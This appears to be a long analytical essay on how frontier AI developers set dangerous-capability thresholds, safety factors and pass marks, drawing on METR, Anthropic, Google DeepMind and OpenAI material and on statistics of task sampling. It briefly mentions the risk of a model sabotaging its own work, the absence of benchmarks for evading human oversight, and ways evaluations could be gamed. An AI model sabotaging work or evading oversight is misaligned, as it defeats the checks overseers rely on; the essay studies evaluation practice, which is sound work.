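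Four factors of 3 multiply to 81. This allows for all four errors being at their worst at once, which is very unlikely if they are independent. Let each error be log-normal with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 3. Variances of independent logarithms add, so the combined 95% factor is

exp(√((ln *F*₁)² + (ln *F*₂)² + (ln *F*₃)² + (ln *F*₄)²))

If every *F* is 3, the square root is 2 ln 3 and the combined factor is 3², or 9. If the developer multiplied the factors instead, the limit would be nine times stricter than 95% confidence requires.

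The errors are probably not independent, though. A poor scaffold lowers the measured score and also makes tests miss capabilities. If every pair of errors has the same correlation on the logarithmic scale, the combined factor is:

| Correlation | Combined 95% factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 81 |

A median of 1 is also too optimistic for some of these errors. It means the test is as likely to overstate the model's capability as to understate it. This may be true of random measurement error, but better elicitation and further training mostly increase capability. If each of the four errors had a median of 1.5 and the same 95th percentile of 3, the combined factor for independent errors would be 1.5⁴ × 2², or about 20. The medians multiply in full, and only the uncertainty around them partly cancels.

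Developers should correct for a known gap first and keep the safety factor for what remains uncertain. They should also avoid counting the same error twice. For example, METR calculates its interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks, so the interval already allows for some of the error from having a limited number of tasks. Adding the full allowance from a tolerance bound would count some of that error again.

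### The cost of a false alarm

A factor of 81 gives more protection than one of 9, but it also stops more models that are harmless. If the capability threshold is 100 hours, a factor of 81 requires action at a measured horizon of 1.2 hours, while a factor of 9 requires it at 11 hours. By METR's current measurements, GPT-5 would trigger the stricter limit but not the looser one.

The right percentile depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If a missed danger is 19 times worse, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1 in 20. This corresponds to 95% confidence and, for the independent errors above, a combined factor of 9. If a missed danger is 99 times worse, the cutoff is 1 in 100 and the factor rises to 22. If it is four times worse, the factor falls to about 3.

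The main argument for large factors is that a ratio of 99 may be far too low for a catastrophe. But the harm from a false alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. METR recommended very conservative thresholds for its 2024 protocol because a developer could respond by pausing to build better tests instead of immediately taking expensive measures against a risk that might not exist.

This suggests using a larger factor to trigger more testing and a smaller one to trigger costly safeguards. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours. With a 99% factor of 22, further testing would start at 1.8 hours. If the new tests halve the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale, the factor falls to 4.7, and the costly safeguards can wait until 8.5 hours at the same confidence level.

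METR warned that under this arrangement, a developer facing commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wants, so METR called for independent experts to examine them. A limit that every leading model has passed, such as METR's one-hour bound, also does little to help a developer decide which models need stronger safeguards.

Better elicitation can reduce the safety factor cheaply. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, five runs on each of the 71 cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' data would cost around $3,600 and replace an assumed factor of 7 with a measurement. Some allowance would still be needed, because all ten models tested on those tasks were still improving at the limit.

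A developer that publishes a model's weights has the strongest reason to use a large safety factor, because it cannot recall them if a later test gives a worse result. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that simulating an attacker puts an upper limit on the risk only if the simulated attacker is at least as dangerous as the real one. Even a determined simulation may not meet that condition, because scaffolds or post-training methods might improve radically after release, and a real attacker could then get much more out of the same model.

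## What pass marks and safety buffers have AI developers used?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have allowed for gaps in their tests by setting the pass mark below the capability threshold, rather than multiplying a model's score by a safety factor. The safety buffer is the distance between the pass mark and the threshold. OpenAI compares its models with human experts on several test suites, then makes an overall judgement.

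### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model would trigger the tests at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

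The buffer has to be larger than the test interval. Suppose a model would reach the pass mark at 100 units of effective compute and the capability threshold at 600. If Anthropic tests it at 99 units, it falls just short of the pass mark. The next test comes at 396 units, when the model is well past the mark but still below the threshold. Compute can then grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model reaches the threshold, which gives the testers some time to finish.

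If the true buffer were only threefold, the model would reach the pass mark at 200 units. If it were tested at 199 units, it would fall just short, and the next test would come at 796, after it had crossed the threshold at 600.

Anthropic (2026) lists ways in which it fell short of the first version of its policy. In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold buffer, and it had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

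Some of the tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic said the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An employee who worked on the policy later clarified, in a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, that the under-elicitation had been significant, but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to carry them over. This defence is reasonable while the distance is large, but it weakens as models approach the threshold, which is when the size of the buffer matters.

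Anthropic also set a pass mark in advance for one capability. If a model reached an overall success rate of 50% on a list of autonomy tasks, Anthropic would treat it as showing early signs of being able to replicate itself. The model would then need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI safety levels.

The 50% mark was definite enough for anyone to check, but in October 2024 Anthropic decided that the abilities it was meant to detect did not require ASL-3 safeguards. A model with those abilities would now prompt only further testing and faster preparation of safeguards.

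### From a fixed buffer to a written argument

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same revision. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Anthropic would instead argue that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds, using informal estimates of what further scaling would add.

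Anthropic kept the fourfold compute interval between tests but extended the time interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls this weaker than the original commitment, partly because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due.

Version 3.0, released in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now describes its capability thresholds in words and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it presents the evidence and argues for a conclusion about the risk.

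Anthropic also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It reasons that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace of AI development.

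#### Thresholds that need rewording

Verbal thresholds have been hard to pin down. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.
- AI progress doubles in speed, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that further acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so doubled progress multiplies it by 81. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the speed it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest speed it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

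Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, because overall progress would not be accelerating. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

Anthropic has since told investors that it may soon reach this threshold, though it has not found that any current model exceeds it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic also said it had not always noticed an acceleration immediately. A developer may therefore be late to notice that it has crossed a threshold defined by the pace of progress.

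The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons had a different problem. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety.) Anthropic wrote that, on a literal reading of the threshold, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to people trying to make such weapons. It argued that this reading did not match the risk it was worried about, and said it would probably change the wording.

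Anthropic raised the threshold in May. It now requires a model that could substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to making such weapons. The new wording describes the threat much more clearly, but Anthropic adopted it after finding that its models met the old wording, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was necessary or just convenient.

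### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It uses early-warning evaluations to check whether a model is approaching one, and each evaluation has a pass mark called an alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold may not have reached the critical level, but it or a successor might do so before the next round of tests.

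Google DeepMind measures its safety buffer in effective compute or months. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

If progress speeds up, a buffer set in effective compute gives testers less time to respond. At Anthropic's illustrative growth rate of ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, but at 81-fold a year it would last about five. A three-month buffer would keep the response time fixed, but it would have to cover a threefold increase in compute instead of a 1.7-fold one. A developer that sets its buffer in months would therefore have to lower its alert threshold whenever progress accelerated.

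### How OpenAI combines several suites

OpenAI has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, which from most to least capable are Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI used four suites to judge whether they were High in biology and three to judge whether they were Critical. OpenAI calls the pass marks "indicative thresholds". The table gives Sol's results unless it names another model.

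| Suite | Number of tasks | Statistic | Pass mark | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (High) | 350 questions | Share with every correct statement chosen and no wrong one | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (High) | 108 questions | Share correct | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 43.5% |
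| Tacit knowledge (High) | 60 questions | Share correct, counting refusals as correct | 80% | Score of the experts' most common answers | 84.1% (Terra) |
| TroubleshootingBench (High) | 156 questions | Share correct | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | 48.0% |
| Virus shell packaging (Critical) | 1,000 predictions | Rank correlation with laboratory results | 0.600 | Expert advice, preliminary | 0.529 |
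| Protein binding (Critical) | 492 binding sites on 43 proteins | Success at finding the one design in five that binds | 30% | Survey of 20 experts and OpenAI's own specialists | Below the mark |
| DNA design (Critical) | 550 designs | Share that beat a free design tool | 90% | Survey of 20 experts and OpenAI's own specialists | Below the mark |

Results on three of the four High suites were above the pass mark, and OpenAI treated all three models as High as a precaution. No result on the Critical suites reached the mark, so OpenAI ruled that level out. It also considered red-teaming, external tests and earlier laboratory studies.

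OpenAI does not present passing three of the four suites as a fixed rule. Requiring a pass on all four would have kept GPT-5.6 below High. All four suites measure troubleshooting or hands-on laboratory knowledge, so passing three of them is weaker evidence than passing three unrelated tests.

#### What the High marks measure

Three of the High pass marks compare a model's average score with a percentile of experts' average scores, so a model could answer every question about one dangerous step correctly and still fall below the mark.

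OpenAI does not explain why it chose the 80th percentile. The virologists averaged 22.1%, so using their average as the mark would have set it almost a third lower than 31%. The 80th percentile seems fairly permissive, since the High threshold concerns help for novices, who could presumably learn a lot from an average expert. The choice made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored far above both figures on this suite.

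The percentiles are also uncertain because there were only 12 scientists. There is a 7% chance that all 12 score below the true 80th percentile of similar experts, and a 91% confidence interval for that percentile runs from the seventh-lowest score to the highest. A different 12 scientists could easily have moved the 36.4% mark by much more than a tenth of a point.

Whether a model scores above the pass mark can depend on how the developer counts refusals. On the tacit knowledge suite, the earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the answers it gave and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and partial refusals as correct. Only the second figure is above the mark. Counting refusals as correct gives a sensible upper estimate, because an attacker may find a way around them. It also works as a safety factor, although OpenAI does not call it one.

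On ProtocolQA, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed if its odds of a correct answer had been about 1.5 times higher. That increase is close to the 1.4-fold gain METR got from giving GPT-4 better prompts and tools, and far smaller than the gains from larger budgets in AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI says its evaluations are a lower bound on what a model can do, but it adds no explicit margin to this score.

#### What the Critical marks measure

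The Critical marks have less direct evidence behind them, because no human baseline or past attack shows how much skill at protein design would make a new pathogen feasible. OpenAI reasons that errors build up over the many steps of an experiment, so a model makes a real difference only once its success rate at each step is fairly high. This reasoning supports setting a high mark but does not determine the exact number.

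How demanding a pass mark is depends heavily on the test. On the protein task, picking one of five designs at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the 30% mark is only one and a half times the rate from guessing. For virus shells, OpenAI reports that a simple baseline scores 0.288, but it does not explain how the experts' advice led to 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.528, which suggests little recent progress on the task but does not show how far either model is from the Critical threshold itself.

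#### Cyber marks without a score

In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a single high-level instruction.

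In CVE-Bench, one High suite, models try to attack web applications that have known kinds of flaw. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each and reported the average success rate for a single attempt. It prefers this to the rate of success in at least one attempt because consistent attackers spend less and are harder to detect. That reasoning does not cover an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

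To test for Critical capability, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol long, well-resourced attempts to find flaws in widely used software, some lasting several days. Sol found credible flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but it produced no complete exploit of critical severity. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical, and that Terra and Luna must be too because they were weaker on other cyber tests.

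The pass mark here is in effect a single complete success. Sol had none, but how reassuring that is depends on how many targets it attempted, and OpenAI does not give that number in its account of the test.

In an outside evaluation by Irregular, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, and none of the nine hardest. If those nine are a random sample of similar challenges, Sol's true success rate on them could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. The overall success rate of 10% also looks low, given that some of the successes involved serious flaws in widely used systems.

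### What happens when a suite is saturated?

A suite is saturated when the leading models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish them. A saturated suite can still show that a model is above the pass mark, but not how far above.

OpenAI developed its long written questions about biological threats with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In a comparison by Anterola and colleagues, GPT-4o had partly saturated them in August 2024, and GPT-5 had saturated them at all five stages of creating a threat in August 2025. The seven biology suites in the GPT-5.6 card do not include these questions and focus on laboratory troubleshooting and biological design.

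Some of the replacement evaluations may also be becoming less useful. GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on both the tacit knowledge suite and TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI suggests saturation and noise as explanations. Noise is plausible for both. Saturation is less plausible for TroubleshootingBench, where the best GPT-5.6 score was 48%, unless many of the remaining questions have no answer a model could reasonably find.

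OpenAI's hacking challenges became too easy even sooner. Models had saturated most of an older set, so OpenAI assembled 63 new challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved even with a lot of compute. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7%. All three GPT-5.6 models exceeded the High mark on this suite, but OpenAI doesn't explain why it set the mark there. It had to rely on the longer attempts against real software to judge whether Sol was Critical.

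Developers have turned to evidence that is closer to real work but harder to reduce to a score. In its evaluations of AI research ability, OpenAI dropped one suite that was becoming saturated and another that contained unsolvable problems. In one replacement, models must find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Another measures how much faster a model can make low-level code run on OpenAI's hardware.

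OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 was below High in AI self-improvement. It noted that Sol and Terra had improved meaningfully on the bugs but still solved only some of the difficult ones. This shows the direction of progress, but a reader would have trouble predicting what result would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

Anthropic measures how much its models help people plan a biological attack by having experts write protocols with and without a model, then comparing their scores. According to Anterola and colleagues, experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5 as without one. Anthropic had set a pass mark of 2 in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

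These trials test the threat much more directly than multiple-choice questions. But the samples were small, and Anthropic reported the ratios without confidence intervals. A result of 1.97 can hardly show that the true ratio is below 2. A developer following METR's 2024 rule would probably have to run more trials or treat the model as above the threshold.

Developers use expert judgement when test results are inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a separate report on whether the model might sabotage its work, one of the main dangers the threshold is meant to control. This was a cautious response to an unclear result, because the safeguard no longer depended on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

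### Can outsiders compare the thresholds?

Anterola and colleagues argue that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold or to compare thresholds across companies. A company could then set a less strict threshold while claiming to meet similar safety commitments, and its competitors would face pressure to do the same.

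The wording of the thresholds supports this criticism:

| Company | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold since February 2026 | AI progress at twice the expected speed, plausibly because of automation, or full replacement of research staff |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
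| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the harm that would result, so a model could be rated High by OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, but the company still tests its models' hacking ability.

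The thresholds for AI research represent similar amounts of extra progress. A year at double speed produces 12 months more progress than usual, and so do three months at five times the usual speed, which produce 15 months' progress. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common minimum of five times the usual speed for at least three months, measured on a composite of many benchmarks.

They test this on Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the composite score, its models improved by 43.6 points a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos, compared with 16.4 points a year between two earlier Claude models. The ratio is 2.7, which is well below five but above the figure of two in Anthropic's own threshold.

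Mythos did not necessarily cross Anthropic's threshold, which also depends on the cause of the acceleration and uses a different baseline. The faster pace had also lasted only about four and a half months, for a gain of roughly seven extra months of progress instead of 12. Still, the two headline figures alone would lead a reader to opposite conclusions from the same data.

#### The case for keeping judgement

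Anthropic gives several reasons for not fixing its tests in advance. Predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger far below the real threshold, and specific methods go out of date. Its most accurate tests also change so often that its board could not practically approve each one beforehand. The short life of OpenAI's hacking suite supports the point about frequent change, and Anthropic's old 50% mark triggered too early.

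A common pass mark would have the same problems. In biology, Anterola and colleagues found no test that was unsaturated, had been validated across companies and covered every step from planning to attack. They offer a specification for a future threshold, not a threshold that a regulator could apply now.

Developers should not make the decision alone, even though tests need to change. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says that third parties should ideally judge the arguments. Its current policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model over the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

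According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company revise its tests but committed it to pausing training and investigating if a model triggered one before adequate safeguards were ready. If Anthropic decided that the test had been too cautious, it had to construct new tests and publish the change to its policy before resuming training. This procedure leaves room for judgement, but the developer bears the delay while it explains why the test was too cautious.

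## Are the tasks a fair sample of the work the threshold is about?

A score of 53% describes how a model did on one suite of tasks, but a capability threshold is about work outside the suite, such as breaking into company networks. To connect the two, testers need a target population, which is the set of real-world tasks the threshold is supposed to cover. They then have to pick their tasks at random from that population, or know how their selection differs from a random one.

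*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates error bars by assuming that testers picked their questions at random from a huge, unseen collection. The suite's average then estimates the average of the whole collection, with a calculable error. But the calculation works for any collection, so it can't show which collection the result applies to. If a small team wrote the tasks, the error bars describe how much the average might vary if the same team wrote more tasks in the same way.

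*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The model will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real-world tasks do not come from standard sets. Barnett and Thiergart think a model might do much better in real use, because the test tasks may be too narrow or a user may find an approach that the testers did not try.

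How dangerous a model looks can depend on how testers define the target population. If the threshold is about attacks on mid-sized companies, testers could count each company once or each type of security flaw once. A model that can exploit only one very common flaw would look dangerous if they count companies but weak if they count flaws. Testers could also count attempted attacks, but attackers will prefer targets that the model can handle, so the population would change with each new model. It seems better to define the population by possible targets and account for attackers' choices in the threat model.

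The definition of the work can matter more than the statistics. According to METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of its time-horizon paper, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon on software tasks would therefore have a horizon of one to three minutes on visual computer use.

### How tasks get into a suite

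Benchmarks rarely select their tasks at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it exclusively. 12.3% took all their tasks from easily available datasets, and a further 27.0% took some of them that way.

Tasks chosen for convenience can differ from the target population in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model would do with larger numbers.

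Most of these benchmarks do not test dangerous abilities, but people who test for those abilities face similar pressures. METR balances realism and variety against the cost of building and running each task, and it needs tasks that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes other differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues listed in METR's original paper. None of their tasks involve other agents, few penalize a single mistake (partly because such tasks would make the human attempts more expensive), and the environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it. Some tasks are also too dangerous to run for real. Testers cannot let a model attack a working power grid, for example, so they have to use a simulation.

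These choices can make a result too high or too low. Scoring tasks by program probably makes models look more capable than they are, because developers can train models on any task that a program can score. For a danger threshold, overestimating capability is at least the more cautious error.

METR also mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. Leaving out easy tasks lowers a model's average score and can make a limit set at a low percentile of tipping points too high. In the earlier example of ten tasks, leaving out the two easiest more than doubled the 5th percentile.

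Some abilities may have no tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned reliability. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis covers public benchmarks. Developers run other tests for some of these abilities, but an outsider who relies on public benchmark results would learn nothing about these three.

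### What happened when METR changed its suite

METR's January 2026 task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or recorded human time of 53 others. It removed or changed tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work.

The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five.

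METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Here are six of them:

| Model | 50% horizon on the old suite, in minutes (95% interval) | 50% horizon on the new suite, in minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
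| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

If a developer had set its threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the old suite and above it on the new one. METR also switched to new testing software, but found that this explained only a small part of the changes.

When METR updated its task suite, older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, though the two calculations use slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the suite without "a rigid selection criteria".

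Nearly all the new estimates in the table lie within the old intervals, but this is less reassuring than it seems. The intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, as METR notes in discussing the trend, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one. With so much overlap, the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow. Even so, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell outside its old interval.

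The additional long tasks did make the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. A cautious developer that used the upper bound as the model's score would have recorded 21 hours before the change and 12 hours after it, even though the central estimate rose. The new tasks therefore removed much of the need for a safety factor to cover measurement error.

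But the interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Witkin points out that METR treats the human times as fixed when it calculates its intervals. This matters most for the longest tasks, where nearly all the times are estimates.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a LessWrong post by someone who wrote one of these tasks, shows how rough an estimate can be. (HCAST is the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks.) The contributor says that nobody in METR's timed trials completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had hired. The contributor and the tester were both paid more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The contributor says that both people reported honestly, and found that leaving out all the estimated tasks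 hardly changed the overall trend. But models at the time rarely succeeded at the longest tasks, so errors in the lengths of those tasks had little effect. The leading models now succeed at them more often, so such errors matter more.

### Do a few tasks decide the result?

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the 14 tasks of one to four hours that determined the best models' horizons in 2025 were also easy to train for. METR had published descriptions of its tasks, and most in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning work. A developer could buy or generate similar tasks and train on them. Developers might even train for the tasks by accident, since they already want their models to be good at such work.

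The post uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet to show how much a few tasks can affect a model's time horizon. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. If we treat those six as independent draws, the true success rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking. If so, the horizon partly reflects the topics of those tasks and not just their length.

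People from METR replied in the comments. One, speaking personally, showed that a different curve also gives exponential growth. This commenter attributed the trend to models' raw scores rising steadily on tasks whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. An author of the original paper disagreed with some of the post's claims but considered the limited number and distribution of tasks among the method's biggest weaknesses.

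METR's January note explains that the paper's main purpose was to estimate the long-run trend, which depends little on the exact horizon of any one model. If GPT-2's horizon were three seconds instead of half a second, the slope would be much the same, because the data span several orders of magnitude. Tasks and human attempts were very expensive, so METR did only the work necessary for the main result. The note's author has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

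This is a good defence of the trend, but it does not help a developer who has to decide whether a particular model is above a limit, because that decision depends on the tasks with lengths near the limit. METR and its critic largely agree on this point.

The risk of gaming is also different for a safety threshold. Training on similar tasks would make a model look more capable, which doesn't help a developer that wants to stay below a limit. It would gain more by filling the relevant range with tasks that are unusually hard for its models, or by not training the model on tested topics that an attacker could easily train it on later.

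Leading models now have horizons longer than four hours, so their horizons depend more on the longest tasks. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of research engineering tasks.

### Related tasks count for less

A large suite may contain less information than its size suggests, because testers often write several versions of the same task, and a model that can do one version can usually do the others.

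Suppose a model fails all 40 tasks of some dangerous kind. If the tasks are independent, a model with a true success rate of *p* would fail them all with probability (1 − *p*)^40. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 7%, so testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 7%.

Now suppose the 40 tasks form ten families of four. Let *ρ* be the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 if the tasks are unrelated and 1 if a family always passes or fails together. A standard rule in survey statistics gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative:

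effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *m* is the number in each family. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of tasks is 40/2.5 = 16, and the upper bound rises to 17%.

| Correlation within families | Effective number of tasks | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 23 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 17% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

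The rule is only approximate when the model has no successes. If the families' success rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling rates, the bound for a correlation of 0.5 is about 14%. Either way, the suite rules out much less than 40 independent failures would. Similarly, bounding a 5th percentile would take about 148 tasks instead of 59 if the tasks came in families like these.

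Correlations this strong do occur. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions on three tests. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large, so its 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. It was only 1.10 on another reading test, so the number of questions per passage does not by itself determine the size of the correction.

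Testers can't estimate the correlation from a model that fails every task. Miller's correction is calculated from how results vary around their average. If every result is zero, there is no variation, so the calculated standard error is also zero, as if the testers were certain. They could instead estimate the correlation from other models that sometimes succeed at the same tasks, and assume it is similar for the model they are testing.

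The usual formula for independent tasks has the same problem when there are no successes. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, and they were less reliable with fewer questions. Intervals corrected for grouped questions, like Miller's, were also too narrow for small tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, or Wilson intervals if the questions are independent. For 40 independent failures, a Bayesian calculation that starts with all success rates equally likely again gives an upper bound of about 7%.

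Tasks in different families could still be related if they come from the same author, run on the same software or have similar scoring rules.

### What testers can do

#### Sampling within groups

Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling. To stratify, testers divide the target population of tasks into groups, such as types of attack, and pick tasks at random within each group. This guarantees some tasks of every type. It also lets testers sample more tasks where they need precision, such as near the threshold, and correct for the extra tasks when they calculate an average.

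Stratifying requires a list of what the population contains. Such lists exist for ordinary work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) used a government catalogue of work activities to match 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks to 1,016 US occupations. A developer worried about attacks has no equally complete catalogue but could start with the steps in its threat model. The sample would then represent only the threats that analysts had thought of.

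Testers should be careful about dividing tasks by how hard they look. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compared question writers' difficulty labels for a set of expert science questions with how hard the questions were for 22 models, and found only a weak relationship. A group labelled "hard" may therefore contain many tasks that are easy for a model, and a low percentile depends on those tasks.

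#### Reweighting the results

If the suite already exists, testers can give more weight to the kinds of task it has too few of. Each task's weight is its kind's share of the target population divided by that kind's share of the suite.

Suppose a suite has 36 coding tasks and 4 network intrusion tasks, and a model completes 9 of the coding tasks and 3 of the intrusion tasks. Its average is 30%. If the target population is half coding and half intrusion, each intrusion task should count nine times as much as a coding task, and the weighted average is 50%.

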